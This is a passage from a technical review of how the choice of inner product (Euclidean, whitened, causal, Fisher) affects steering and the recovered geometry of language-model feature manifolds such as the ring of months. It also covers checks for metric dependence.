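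### Logit differences and probabilities

Park, Choe and Veitch introduced the causal product, and in a later paper with Nief they criticise it for relying on logit differences. The log-odds between two words can stay fixed while their probabilities change, because the probabilities also depend on every other logit. This is how "woman" rather than "queen" could become the top word in one of the original steering tests. The size of a logit change is also a poor guide to the change in probability, as the two-token calculation shows.

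The criticism applies to the causal product as a measure of output change. It doesn't affect the result that causal steering leaves the log-odds of separable concepts unchanged. Dual steering gives no such guarantee, because it can change the odds between two very unlikely words while adding almost nothing to the KL divergence. The experiments in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* don't show which guarantee is more useful, since they compare dual steering only with the Euclidean method.

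### How far the metric is from Euclidean

If G were close to a multiple of the identity, Euclidean distances would match Fisher distances up to scale. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, tested this in GPT-2 Small, where d is 768 and they could compute G exactly. They found the multiple cI closest to G and divided the remaining difference by the size of G, measuring both by the square root of the sum of squared entries. This relative deviation has a simple form:

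min over c of ‖G − cI‖ / ‖G‖ = √(1 − r/d), where r = (sum of eigenvalues)² / (sum of squared eigenvalues)

The number r is roughly the number of directions with substantial weight in the metric. If all directions had equal weight, r would be 768 and the deviation would be 0. The table gives medians over 100 contexts per layer, along with an effective rank, which measures the number of directions using the entropy of the eigenvalues.

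| Layer | Relative deviation | Effective rank | Largest eigenvalue divided by smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.996 | 18 | 95 million |
| 6 | 0.994 | 29 | 71 million |
| 9 | 0.978 | 117 | 50 million |
| 11 | 0.980 | 131 | 49 million |

When the relative deviation is near 1, small differences in it correspond to large differences in r. Layer 3's value of 0.996 corresponds to an r of about 6, and layer 9's value of 0.978 to about 33, so layer 3 is much more concentrated. At layer 3, switching from the Euclidean metric to G could change the ratio of two small steps by a factor of nearly 10,000.

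In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, Wang and colleagues found effective ranks between 3 and 6 out of 4,096. These figures come from an approximation that keeps only 50 directions, so they can't exceed 50. The contexts also came from steering tests that select fairly concentrated predictions, which lowers the rank.

Picozzi links this concentration to token probabilities. After putting the unembedding vectors on a standard scale, Picozzi multiplied each token's probability by its vector's squared distance from the current mean and sorted the results. The sorted values predicted the eigenvalues of H without any fitting. Across nine models, the typical error for the 8th to 32nd eigenvalues was a factor of 1.15 to 1.23. The longest directions at the last layer therefore depend largely on the few tokens likely in that context.

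### Does the correction matter in practice?

G is strongly anisotropic, but using it improves steering less than one would expect from its eigenvalues. Wang and colleagues steered three verb concepts with G and with the identity, and compared the KL divergence over words outside the concept at equal target probability. The median divergence with the identity was 1.30 times that with G in GPT-2 Small, and 1.79 and 2.45 times in the early and middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. At the deepest layers tested in the two larger models, the difference was not significant.

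The gain also depends on the concept. If the concept's vector Jᵀβ lies along an eigenvector of G, both metrics give the same steering direction, however uneven the other eigenvalues are. Wang and colleagues found that, at the deepest layers, the vector's spread over the eigenvectors became a good predictor of the gain in individual cases.

Picozzi reports larger differences. In 16 models, Euclidean steering accumulated about 11 to 127 times as much KL divergence as steering with G for the same change in the objective. The objective changed by at most 0.4 nats, whereas Wang and colleagues raised the target probability to as much as 0.9. Picozzi also measured divergence over the whole output, including the intended change, so the two sets of ratios are not directly comparable.

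A more direct test of the metric compares predicted with measured KL divergence. Picozzi made small changes to activations at three depths in 11 models and predicted each divergence from ½uᵀGu, with no fitted constant. Across 99 measurements, the ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and a range of 0.948 to 1.224. The formula must hold for small enough steps, so the result mainly confirms that the calculation works at step sizes researchers can measure. For larger interventions, Picozzi predicted the ratio of the output change caused by Euclidean steering to that caused by steering with G. The measured ratio fell to 92, 86 and 76 per cent of the prediction as the intervention grew.

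Picozzi tested the Fisher prediction on sparse autoencoder features, which researchers study, by removing a single active feature from Pythia-410M in each of 303 cases and measuring the change in output. The prediction had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the measured KL divergence, compared with 0.896 for the strength of the feature's activation.

Sparse autoencoders are usually trained to minimize Euclidean reconstruction error. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) points out that reducing this error need not preserve distances under the pullback metric. The paper cites earlier work in which replacing an activation with its reconstruction raised a model's loss several times as much as a random error of the same size. Its own experiments measure only Euclidean geometry, so they don't show how much of the problem a Fisher-based error would solve.

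### Agreement between models

Picozzi's preprint, from September 2026, also tests whether different models have the same output geometry. Ten models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters processed the same 200 sentence beginnings from Wikipedia. For each model, Picozzi computed the distance between every two next-token distributions P and P′:

distance = 2 arccos Σ_y √(P(y) P′(y))

The Fisher–Rao distance between two distributions is the length of the shortest path between them when the path may pass through any distribution over the vocabulary. The rank correlation between two models' distances measures how similarly the models order the same pairs of contexts from near to far.

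| Distances compared | Average rank correlation between models |
|---|---|
| Fisher–Rao distances between outputs | 0.88 |
| Cosine distances between mid-layer activations | 0.62 |
| Cosine distances between last-layer activations | 0.61 |

The higher agreement for outputs is expected, since training pushes all the models towards the same next-token probabilities. The activation figures use raw cosines, which rogue dimensions can dominate, so whitening might reduce the gap. The Fisher–Rao distances compare only the final distributions and don't use G at the middle layer. The result supports using output geometry to compare models, but it doesn't show that the pullback metric recovers the right shape for a feature manifold inside a single model.

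### Confident predictions shrink the metric

If the most likely token has probability p, its unembedding vector is γ_top and u is any step, then

uᵀ Cov[γ | λ] u ≤ (1 − p) × the largest value of (uᵀ(γ_y − γ_top))² over all tokens y

As p approaches 1, every length approaches zero. When k tokens share nearly all the probability, at most k − 1 independent directions have appreciable length. Park and colleagues give the example of a context that allows only "father" and "uncle". The difference between those two words has nonzero length, but the difference between "father" and "mother" may have almost none, so the dual steering equation can have no usable solution.

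Some directions have almost no length, whatever the model predicts. One example is the direction of h just before a final RMSNorm, which removes the scale of h. Wang and colleagues show that normalisation inside the earlier blocks doesn't have the same effect, because each block adds its result to the running sum, which still contains the original h.

Fisher lengths on a feature manifold depend on how predictable the next token is. The same change of month can have a large Fisher length when the next token must be the month, and almost none when the next token is obviously a comma. Another problem is that the Fisher–Rao distance between distributions can't exceed π, so it saturates when predictions are very different. Suppose each of twelve contexts gives 98.9 per cent to its own month and 0.1 per cent to every other month. All pairs of distributions are then 3.0 apart, and the months form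 a regular simplex, as they do when whitened by their own covariance.

### Damping brings back the choice of coordinates

Measuring a length requires only G, but steering requires the inverse of G. Researchers therefore usually invert G + αI, where α is a constant. Park and colleagues used α = 0.005 in the last-layer experiments. When the probe direction has almost no Fisher length at the current prediction, the added term first moves the activation towards less certain predictions, after which the direction becomes measurable.

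As in regularised whitening, the added αI transforms consistently with G only under rotations and reflections. If α is fixed, even a change of units alters the relative weight of the two terms. Multiplying all activations by t > 1 shrinks G by a factor of t², so αI counts for more. Wang and colleagues avoid this by scaling α with the eigenvalues of G, which handles uniform rescaling but not stretching some directions more than others.

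Picozzi stretched the coordinates at the last layer of Pythia-410M by unequal amounts and measured the effect on the steering direction for 12 prompts. When the damping matrix changed along with the coordinates, the direction stayed the same to within about one part in a trillion. When Picozzi instead used a new identity matrix for damping in the stretched coordinates, the median relative error was 1.23, so the error was typically larger than the correct vector.

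The remedy is to add αR, where R transforms in the same way as G. R can be the inverse activation covariance, or the original identity matrix if the researcher transforms it along with the coordinates. But in directions where G is nearly zero, lengths then depend almost entirely on R, so the researcher must still choose between Euclidean and whitened distances there, without guidance from the model's output.

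### Information that the next token doesn't need

A model can hold information that has no effect on the next token. After "The meeting in July", the next word may be "will" whatever the month, but the activation at "July" can still encode the month, and later positions can read it through attention when it becomes relevant. G depends only on the next-token distribution at the current position, so the difference between July and March may have almost no length under G. Zaher and colleagues describe directions that the Jacobian maps to zero as perturbations invisible to the output. A whitened distance can still register the difference between the months, because it depends on what a linear readout could recover, whether or not the model uses it for the next token.

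Also measuring changes in the predictions for later tokens would capture some of this delayed use. Picozzi evaluated some interventions over whole continuations, although the metric still came from the last position of each prompt. In those tests, Picozzi averaged G over four reference prompts and used this fixed matrix to find a single activation change to use on other prompts. When this change and the Euclidean alternative had an equal effect on the prompts used to find the change, it caused about a third to a sixth as much KL divergence on the reference continuations as the Euclidean alternative did.

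Averaging also leaves fewer directions with zero length, because a direction has zero length under the averaged metric only if it has zero length in every context included. The averaged metric transforms correctly under reparameterisation and gives one inner product for a whole layer. But like the activation covariance, it depends on which texts the researcher chooses.

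## How a mismatched inner product changes a manifold's shape

A researcher can measure the same twelve averages, one for each month, with a Euclidean, whitened or causal inner product, or with a Fisher matrix averaged over many contexts. Switching from one to another stretches the whole set of points in some directions and squeezes it in others. Some properties of the ring of months stay the same under every such switch, but much of what a plot shows depends on the choice of inner product.

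### Properties that every fixed inner product preserves

As noted at the start, changing from one fixed positive definite Q to another leaves closed loops closed, straight lines straight and parallel lines parallel, and it doesn't affect whether a linear probe exists. Several other properties also survive:

- A curve that doesn't cross itself never gains a crossing, and a manifold keeps the same number of pieces and holes.
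- The flat dimension, meaning the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the manifold, stays the same. A ring that lies in a plane under one Q lies in a plane under all of them.
- The ratio of two lengths along the same line, or along parallel lines, stays the same. A point a third of the way from January to July remains a third of the way.
- A point inside the convex hull of some others stays inside it.

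If Q has a zero eigenvalue, these guarantees fail, and a ring can collapse into a line segment. A local metric such as the Fisher metric preserves topology wherever it is positive definite, but its shortest paths are generally not straight lines.

Angles, curvature, path lengths, principal components, nearest neighbours and clusters all depend on Q. In *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026) distinguish a manifold's extrinsic shape, how it sits in activation space, from its intrinsic geometry, the distances and angles within it. Rolling up a flat sheet changes only its extrinsic shape. They argue that intrinsic geometry reveals more about a network's computations than extrinsic shape does. But intrinsic geometry also depends on the inner product, because they measure each small step on the manifold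 with the Euclidean dot product in the hidden layer. Applying a general linear map to the hidden layer therefore changes the result, although a rotation does not.

### Bounds on distances and angles

Let Q* be a reference matrix and Q the matrix a researcher actually uses. To compare them, find the vectors v_i and numbers μ_i that satisfy

Qv_i = μ_i Q*v_i

The μ_i are the eigenvalues of Q*⁻¹Q, and we can choose the v_i to be orthogonal and of length 1 under Q*. If a step is u = Σ c_i v_i, its squared length is Σ c_i² under Q* and Σ μ_i c_i² under Q. The factor by which the squared length changes is therefore a weighted average of the μ_i:

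μ_min ≤ uᵀQu / uᵀQ*u ≤ μ_max

Let κ = μ_max / μ_min. As in the Euclidean case, the ratio of two distances can change by at most a factor of √κ. The same limit applies to the ratio of two path lengths, since a path's length is the sum of many short distances.

Angles have a similar bound. Take the most stretched direction v₁ and the least stretched direction v₂. The vectors v₁ + v₂ and v₁ − v₂ are orthogonal under Q*. Under Q, their inner product is μ_max − μ_min and each has squared length μ_max + μ_min, so their cosine is

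(μ_max − μ_min) / (μ_max + μ_min) = (κ − 1) / (κ + 1)

No two directions that are orthogonal under Q* can have a larger cosine under Q. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino summarise the difference between two matrices by the spectral ratio, 1 − 1/√κ. The ratio is 0 when one matrix is a multiple of the other and approaches 1 as κ grows.

| κ | Largest change in a ratio of distances | Smallest angle a right angle can become | Spectral ratio |
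|---|---|---|---|
| 1.44 | 1.2 | 80° | 0.17 |
| 4 | 2 | 53° | 0.50 |
| 16 | 4 | 28° | 0.75 |
| 100 | 10 | 11° | 0.90 |
| 160,000 | 400 | 0.3° | 0.998 |

In the three-point example at the start, κ is 6.2, so the right angle at A could have shrunk to as little as 44°, but it shrank only to 60°.

Exchanging Q and Q* gives the same κ, so the bounds alone don't determine which inner product distorts the angles. Marinov and colleagues write that correlations in the data can distort Euclidean angles and that the causal inner product reduces the problem. Calling either product's angles distorted requires a separate reason to treat the other product as the reference.

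The bounds describe the worst case over all of activation space, but a feature manifold usually occupies only a few directions. If the columns of V span those directions, the relevant comparison is between VᵀQV and VᵀQ*V. The κ for this pair can't exceed the κ for Q and Q*, and may be much smaller. The figure of about 160,000 for Gemma-2-2b's unembedding matrix therefore doesn't show that the causal product would greatly distort the model's representation of the months.

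Typical changes are also smaller than the bounds allow. Cain applied a series of increasingly uneven linear maps to the activations of the CIFAR-10 image classifier. One map stretched the most affected direction 20 times as much as the least affected one, so κ was 400. That map could have changed a cosine of 0 to 0.995, but the average cosine changed by only 0.08. Even so, 37 per cent of the activations had a different nearest neighbour afterwards. Small changes in cosine can reorder neighbours that were almost equally close.

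For large κ, the bounds rule out very little. If the averages for the twelve months are affinely independent, some inner product Q places them on an almost flat ring in alphabetical order. So a ring in calendar order is evidence about the model only if the researcher didn't choose Q to produce it.

### A circle stretched along one axis

In this example, the twelve months are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, and we assume the distances between them are correct. We then measure the months with a Q that doubles lengths along one axis of the circle's plane, so κ = 4. The stretched axis passes midway between December and January, and so also midway between June and July. The last column uses a stretch of 4, which gives κ = 16.

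| Pair of months | Circle | Stretched by 2 | Stretched by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December and January | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| January and February | 0.52 | 0.68 | 1.13 |
| February and March | 0.52 | 0.93 | 1.81 |
| March and April | 0.52 | 1.04 | 2.07 |
| March and October | 1.93 | 1.93 | 1.93 |

After the stretch by 2, March is twice as far from April as December is from January. A researcher could conclude that the model separates the months around the start of spring more sharply than those around New Year, but the difference comes entirely from Q.

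Distances measured along the curve are distorted too. The path from December to January has length 0.54 and the path from March to April 1.04, while on the original circle both are 0.52. No single scale factor converts days on the calendar into lengths on the ellipse, so the curve is no longer isometric to the calendar. The curvature, which was 1 everywhere on the circle, now varies from 0.25 to 2. The logarithmic spacing of years that Modell and colleagues found likewise depends on both the curve and the Euclidean inner product.

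A much smaller stretch could account for some published irregularities. Stretching an even ring of seven points by a factor of 1.2 (κ = 1.44) along a suitable axis gives angles from 44° to 60°, the range that Gupta and colleagues measured between neighbouring days of the week. Unevenness of this size is therefore weak evidence about the model unless there is reason to think the inner product is accurate to within a few tens of per cent. The calculation doesn't show that the days are evenly spaced under some better metric, because the order of the angles would also have to match.

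### A ring made of several circles

Real month vectors don't form one flat circle. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, predict their shape from how often the months occur near each other in text. They assume that this depends only on the number of months between them, as Karkada and colleagues also did. In a simple word-embedding model, each month then has a position on several circles at once, each in its own plane. If January is month 0, month m lies at the angle 30km° on circle k. The squared radius of that circle is

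ĉ_k = Σ_d C(d) cos(2πkd/12)

where C(d) is the average normalised co-occurrence of months d apart and the sum runs from d = 0 to 11. Only circles with positive ĉ_k appear. The circle k = 1 goes round once a year, k = 2 goes round every six months, and k = 3 every four months. These components are called harmonics.

Storan and colleagues tested the prediction on 17 million tokens of Wikipedia text. The median step between neighbouring months was 31° on the annual circle and 66° on the six-month circle, compared with predictions of 30° and 60°. Across the first four principal components, the cosine between a month's predicted and actual positions averaged 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the month labels were shuffled. In the first three components, the annual circle bends up and down twice, forming the edge of a saddle that Storan and colleagues call a Pringle.

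The radii have a clear meaning in this word-embedding model because training fits the dot products between word vectors to the co-occurrence statistics, which fixes the Euclidean product up to a rotation. Training a language model doesn't constrain the dot products between activations in this way, so the radii of the circles in those activations depend on Q.

Suppose that the circles for k = 1, 2 and 3 have Euclidean radii 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The squared distance between two months separated by an angle Δ on the annual circle is

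2 Σ_k a_k² (1 − cos kΔ)

where a_k is the radius of circle k. Months 1, 3 and 6 apart are then at distances of 0.80, 1.77 and 2.06.

Whitening by the ring's own covariance gives all three circles the same radius, and much of the calendar order disappears. The months would become a simplex if their averages were affinely independent, but they don't because the three circles span only six dimensions.

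The causal product on activations, Q = Cov(γ), multiplies each circle's squared radius by the variance of the unembedding vectors in that circle's plane. This variance depends on the whole vocabulary, not just the months. The table includes two possible cases, both assuming that Cov(γ) treats the two axes of each circle equally. In the first, the unembedding variances for k = 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 1/4 and 1/16, proportional to the activation variances. In the second, they are 1, 8 and 1, which might happen if many unrelated tokens also differ in the plane of the six-month circle.

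| Months apart | Euclidean | Whitened | Causal, variances 1, 1/4, 1/16 | Causal, variances 1, 8, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 2.56 | 0.58 | 1.55 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 4.00 | 1.10 | 2.69 |
| 3 | 1.77 | 4.00 | 1.50 | 3.18 |
| 4 | 1.94 | 3.46 | 1.79 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 2.03 | 3.67 | 1.95 | 2.42 |
| 6 | 2.06 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.06 |
| Annual circle's share of the variance | 76% | 33% | 94% | 33% |

Distances can be compared only within a column, because the overall scale of Q is arbitrary. The Euclidean distance between two months increases with the number of months separating them, but levels off. After whitening, months three apart are as far from each other as months six apart, and months four apart are closer than both. When the unembedding variances are proportional to the activation variances, the distances come closer to those of a flat circle. With variances of 1, 8 and 1, January is closer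 to July than to March.

Path distance is more robust than chord distance in this example. All four metrics stretch the two axes of each circle equally, so a smooth curve through the months has the same length between any two neighbouring months. The curve therefore stays isometric to the calendar even when the chord distances are out of order. The circle stretched along one axis lost this property because Q scaled the two axes of the same harmonic differently. Metrics based on activation or unembedding covariances generally won't scale the two axes exactly equally either.

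### Which harmonic dominates a PCA plot

PCA under Q ranks each harmonic by its squared radius after the change of metric. A two-dimensional plot therefore shows the annual circle under the Euclidean product and under the causal product with variances 1, 1/4 and 1/16. With variances 1, 8 and 1, it shows the six-month circle instead. Months that are six months apart, such as January and July, then land on the same point, so the twelve months appear as six points. A researcher might conclude that the model confuses these pairs, although the next two components still contain the annual circle that separates them.

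After whitening, all components have equal variance, so the plot may show a mixture of the three circles that depends on rounding errors. The saddle also changes shape. The ratio of its height to the radius of the annual circle is 0.5 under the Euclidean product, 1 after whitening, and 0.25 and 1.41 under the two causal products.

Storan and colleagues describe two cases in which the recovered shape depended on which components were viewed. In one, Berdnikov and Liokumovich had reported that language models place stars and other celestial objects on a sphere. Storan and colleagues reanalysed the same activations. In five of the seven models, they found the sphere's three components and also blocks of five and seven components that correspond to higher harmonics on a sphere. The sphere appears first because its block has the most variance under the Euclidean product. An inner product Q that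 gave enough weight to the block of five would make a three-dimensional plot show a different shape.

The other case uses 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. The theory again predicts several circles. On circle h, moving up a semitone turns a chord by 30h°. If h = 1, chords a semitone apart are neighbours. If h = 5, moving up seven semitones turns a chord by 1,050°, or three full turns less 30°, so chords a fifth apart are neighbours. The chord embeddings show this circle of fifths, familiar from music theory, and the predictions match the embeddings with an average cosine of 0.98. If the embeddings also contain the semitone circle, a metric with different weights could show that one first. Both circles would correctly describe different parts of the same vectors.

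### False shortcuts in neighbour graphs

Modell and colleagues estimated path distances from a network of nearest neighbours, which works only if the links follow the manifold. A mismatched Q can create many more of the false shortcuts that they had to remove by hand.

On the circle stretched by 2, linking each month to its two nearest neighbours still recovers the ring. On the circle stretched by 4, March's two nearest neighbours are February and October, because April is now slightly further away than October. The same happens around the other months near the middle of the ellipse, so the graph splits into two pieces, October to March and April to September. A clustering method based on these links would separate a winter half-year from a summer half-year, and this effect of the stretch could be mistaken for a discovery about the seasons.

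Using three neighbours instead of two reconnects the halves but keeps the false links. The route from March to October then has length 1.93, whereas the links around the ring through January add up to 6.40. Adding neighbours to repair a broken graph can therefore leave the path distances badly wrong.

The ring made of several circles has the same problem. Under the Euclidean product, January's four nearest neighbours are the months one and two steps away. After whitening, they are the months one and four steps away, so the graph links January to May and September. With unembedding variances 1, 8 and 1, January's third-nearest neighbour is July.

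Whitening can also turn a slight irregularity into an outlier. Karkada and colleagues found that when a language model receives single months as input, May lies off the circle through all layers. This is likely because "may" is also a verb, and Storan and colleagues separated the two senses before counting. Suppose the months form a flat circle of radius 1, with May displaced by 0.1 in a third dimension. The Euclidean distance from April to May rises only from 0.52 to 0.53. After whitening by the covariance of these twelve points, May is between 3.9 and 4.0 from every other month, while the other months are at most 3.1 apart. Any nonzero displacement gives the same whitened distances, because whitening rescales the third dimension to a variance of 1.

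Software that offers "geodesic" distance still depends on the choice of Q. *HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025) describes one such tool, for studying the topology of activations. It uses Euclidean distance both to find each point's neighbours and to measure the length of each link. If the graph is disconnected, it uses the Euclidean distance between the pieces.

### Loops that appear and vanish in persistent homology

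Topology doesn't depend on Q, so a topological method could settle whether the months form a ring if the researcher had the complete curve. With only a finite sample, the researcher must decide which points count as connected. Persistent homology lets them postpone that decision by trying every scale. At scale ε, it links all pairs of points no more than ε apart and fills in every triangle whose three corners are linked, as well as the corresponding higher-dimensional shapes. It then records the scales at which each loop appears and fills in.

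For twelve evenly spaced months on a circle of radius 1, a loop appears at a scale of 0.52, when neighbours link up. It fills in at 1.73, when months four apart form triangles such as January, May and September. The ratio of the two scales, 3.3, stays the same when Q is multiplied by a constant but changes when Q stretches directions unevenly.

| Arrangement | Ring's loop appears | Ring's loop fills in | Ratio | Other loops |
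|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0.52 | 1.73 | 3.3 | None |
| Circle stretched by 2 | 1.04 | 2.19 | 2.1 | None |
| Circle stretched by 4 | 2.07 | 2.83 | 1.4 | Four, two of which fill in almost at once |
| Three harmonics, Euclidean | 0.80 | 1.94 | 2.4 | None |
| Three harmonics, whitened | 2.56 | 4.00 | 1.6 | Eight, between 3.46 and 3.67 |
| Twelve affinely independent averages, whitened | 4.90 | 4.90 | 1 | None |

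In the last row, every pair of months links at the same scale, so every triangle fills in immediately and the loop never appears. In the whitened ring of three harmonics, extra loops appear because months four apart link before months two or three apart do. These extra loops soon fill in, but the ring's own loop doesn't last much longer in relative terms. Athreya and Rosen explain that researchers usually treat long-lived features as real structure and short-lived ones as noise. By that standard, someone who whitened the data might dismiss the ring as noise too.

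The eigenvalue bound guarantees that a loop survives a change of metric if its ratio is large enough. Any two points linked at scale ε under Q* are linked at scale ε√μ_max under Q, and any two linked at scale ε under Q are linked at scale ε/√μ_min under Q*. So if a loop has ratio R > √κ under one metric, it also appears under the other, with a ratio of at least R/√κ. The twelve-month circle has R = 3.3, so its loop survives any change of metric with κ below about 11. The stretch by 2 has κ = 4, which guarantees a ratio of at least 1.7, and the actual ratio is 2.1. The stretch by 4 has κ = 16, which is too large for the guarantee to apply.

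Denser sampling makes a loop more robust, because the loop appears at a smaller scale but fills in at about the same one. With 120 evenly spaced points on the circle, R is 33 and the loop survives any κ below about 1,100. But collecting more texts that mention a month won't necessarily fill the gaps between months. If the gaps stay empty, as Gupta and colleagues found for the days of the week, the extra activations gather around the same twelve places and R hardly increases.

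Athreya and Rosen also cite a stability theorem. If every point in each of two sets lies within δ of a point in the other, the scales at which features appear and fill in shift by at most 2δ, apart from very short-lived features. This limits the effect of small errors in the activations but offers little protection against a change of metric, which can move points by more than the radius of the ring.

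Topology measured at a single scale is more fragile. At ε = 1, the circle is in one piece and has a loop, while the circle stretched by 2 is in two pieces and has none. In *Topological Simplification in Predictive Coding Networks*, Shaw, Li and colleagues (2026) encountered this dependence on scale with images of handwritten digits. The points stayed fragmented at small scales and quickly merged at large ones, so the study concentrated on two scales in between. It also normalised the distances to reduce differences in scale between layers, which corrects for uniform stretching but not for a stretch along one axis.

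### Published comparisons of the same activations

Few studies analyse the same activations under several inner products, and most of these compare similarity scores or angles rather than the shape of a feature manifold.

Hu and colleagues measured angles between the same representations under the Euclidean product and under the one they propose. The Euclidean angles shifted away from 90° because the representations share a dominant direction. With the proposed product, the angles centred close to 90° across model families and layers. They take this as support for their product, but any metric that reduces the weight of a shared direction enough would have a similar effect, whether or not the remaining angles reflect meaning. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that the choice of product matters than that theirs is the right one.

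Whitening barely changed the path measures of Toro-Hernández and colleagues in the data sets with longer lists. They say further work is needed to establish when correcting for uneven variance is useful.

In Cain's whitening experiment, the covariance eigenvalues in the network trained on handwritten digits ranged from 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening could change the ratio of two distances by a factor of up to 49. Cain reports that whitening made the eigenvalues equal, but doesn't say how it changed the neighbours or the clusters.

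Topological studies could have made such comparisons but mostly have not. Athreya and Rosen's tool offers Euclidean, cosine, Mahalanobis, geodesic and several other distances, which they describe as complementary views of the same activations. The results they present use cosine distance and concern clusters, not loops. Shaw and colleagues used distances along a neighbour graph for their artificial data and Euclidean distances for the digits, so the metric changed along with the data set.

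No published work appears to compare a language model's representations of months, days or years under the Euclidean, whitened, causal and Fisher metrics. The evidence for the ring of months comes from Euclidean PCA, so nobody yet knows how much of its apparent roundness and even spacing would remain under the other three.

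## Checking whether a recovered shape depends on the metric

Researchers who find that the months form a ring under one inner product can test how much the ring depends on that inner product. The checks need only the model, the labelled activations and some additional text.

| Check | What it detects | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute the shape for a series of matrices from Euclidean to whitened | Conclusions that depend on Q | The conclusion holds for only part of the series |
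| Rewrite the model without changing its outputs | Dependence on the choice of coordinates | The measure partly describes the coordinates, not the model |
| Estimate the covariance on separate data | Distances that whitening has made equal, and sampling error in Q | The distances partly describe the sample |
| Shuffle the labels and try random concepts | Structure that appears whatever the labels mean | The structure is not evidence about the feature |
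| Cross-validate the distances | Inflation by noise | The distances are too large and too similar |
| Compute chord and path distance with the same Q | Bending of the manifold | Straight lines misstate how far apart distant values are |

### From Euclidean to whitened in steps

Comparing only the two extremes shows whether a conclusion changes, but not how much whitening it takes to change it. Regularised whitening supplies one series of intermediate matrices. Another is

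Q_t = Σ^(−t), with t running from 0 (Euclidean) to 1 (whitened)

This keeps the principal directions and gives a direction with variance σ² the weight σ^(−2t).

In the earlier example, the months lie on three circles with radii 1, 0.5 and 0.25. If Σ is the covariance of the ring within its six dimensions, the radii under Q_t are proportional to 1, 0.5^(1−t) and 0.25^(1−t). The table shows how far along the series each of five statements about the ring stays true.

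| Statement | True for |
|---|---|
| A month's two nearest neighbours are the adjacent months | Every t from 0 to 1 |
| July is the furthest month from January | Every t below 1 |
| A month's four nearest neighbours are the months one and two steps away | t below 0.75 |
| The annual circle has more than half of the variance | t below 0.65 |
| Distance grows with the number of months in between | t below 0.5 |

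A researcher could report the first statement without qualification, but the last only with its range. A statement that fails for some t is still true of the activations under the Q that produced it. The causal and Fisher metrics lie outside this series, so a statement that holds for every t may still fail under them. A researcher can add Cov(γ) to the comparison at the last layer, and a Fisher matrix averaged over contexts at any layer.

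Toro-Hernández and colleagues compared their path measures with and without whitening. They first confirmed that the covariance after whitening was close to the identity. They then plotted how much whitening changed the correlation between each pair of measures for four embedding models.

### Rewriting the model

The reparameterisation test also works as an experiment:

1. Draw a random matrix A of a kind that the layer allows, which means a rotation for the running sum and any invertible matrix for the last-layer activation λ.
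2. Apply A to the activations, compensate in the weights, and confirm that the logits have not changed.
3. Recompute the measure from the new activations, including Q, and compare it with the original.

Step 2 requires comparing the old and new logits directly. In Cain's network for handwritten digits, the largest difference was about 0.000015. Unchanged accuracy is weaker evidence that the function is unchanged. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) uses it as a proxy, but supplements it with measures such as the KL divergence between the old and new outputs. For step 3, *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) introduces a reporting format for gradient-based measurements. It includes the largest logit difference, the rank correlation between old and new measurements, the overlap between their top k items, and any change in a decision based on them. The same figures suit lists of nearest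 neighbours.

A measure that changes under a rotation depends on the choice of coordinate axes. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, found this fault in parallel analysis, a common way to decide how many principal components to keep. The method shuffles each coordinate's values among the tokens independently and keeps only the leading components whose variance exceeds what the shuffled data produce.

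On average, shuffling removes the covariances between coordinates and leaves each coordinate's variance unchanged. Suppose the activations have variance 9 along one direction and 1 along another. If these directions are the coordinate axes, the shuffled data also have variances of 9 and 1, so the leading component does not stand out. After a 45° rotation, each coordinate has variance 5, so the largest variance in the shuffled data is about 5 and the component with variance 9 counts as real.

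Karasan tested a program that uses parallel analysis to judge whether a retrieved text contains the evidence needed to answer a question. Across five language models, a typical rotation that preserved the model's output changed the number of components for 79 per cent of the texts and the verdict for 26 per cent. Repeating the analysis with new random shuffles but no rotation changed none of 1,200 verdicts. Scores that do not depend on the axes stayed the same under rotation and were about as accurate at recognising the evidence.

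Euclidean and whitened distance both pass the rotation test, so the test can show that a measure is well defined but not whether it uses the right Q.

### Separate data for the covariance

Whitening twelve averages by their own covariance makes them equidistant, so the covariance has to be estimated from other activations, and from enough of them to be accurate. For N independent, normally distributed d-dimensional activations, random matrix theory predicts that the estimated variance in the worst directions is about (1 − √(d/N))² or (1 + √(d/N))² times the true variance.

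| Activations for d = 4,096 | Estimated variance divided by true variance | Largest resulting error in a ratio of distances |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.25 to 2.25 | Factor of 3 |
| 409,600 | 0.81 to 1.21 | Factor of 1.2 |

Even four activations per dimension can leave large errors. Tokens from the same document resemble each other, so a real corpus needs more activations than the table suggests.

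A simple check is to estimate Σ separately on each half of the corpus and compute the distances with each estimate. If the two sets of distances differ, the corpus is too small. If they agree but a second corpus, such as program code, gives different distances, the shape depends on which texts define normal variation, and more data of the same kind won't remove that dependence.

### Shuffled labels and random concepts

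A researcher can shuffle labels in two useful ways. Reassigning the twelve month names among the twelve averages leaves the points and Q unchanged, so it tests only the order. There are so many possible orders that the calendar order is very unlikely to appear by chance. Reassigning the labels among individual activations before averaging brings all twelve averages close to the overall mean, so it tests whether the months differ at all. If the researcher mistakenly whitens by the covariance of the averages themselves, real and shuffled labels give exactly the same distances, so comparing them reveals the mistake.

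A researcher who tried several matrices Q and kept the one with the clearest ring has to repeat that selection for every shuffle. For almost any order, there is some Q that can produce it, so holding Q fixed across the shuffles would make the chosen ring look more surprising than it is.

Researchers should compare the angles between related concepts with those between random concepts, because whitening can give even nonsense categories near-perfect right angles. This baseline is also better than 90° for Euclidean angles, which Hu and colleagues found shift away from 90° even among 128 entities sampled at random from the database Wikidata.

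### Noise inflates squared distances

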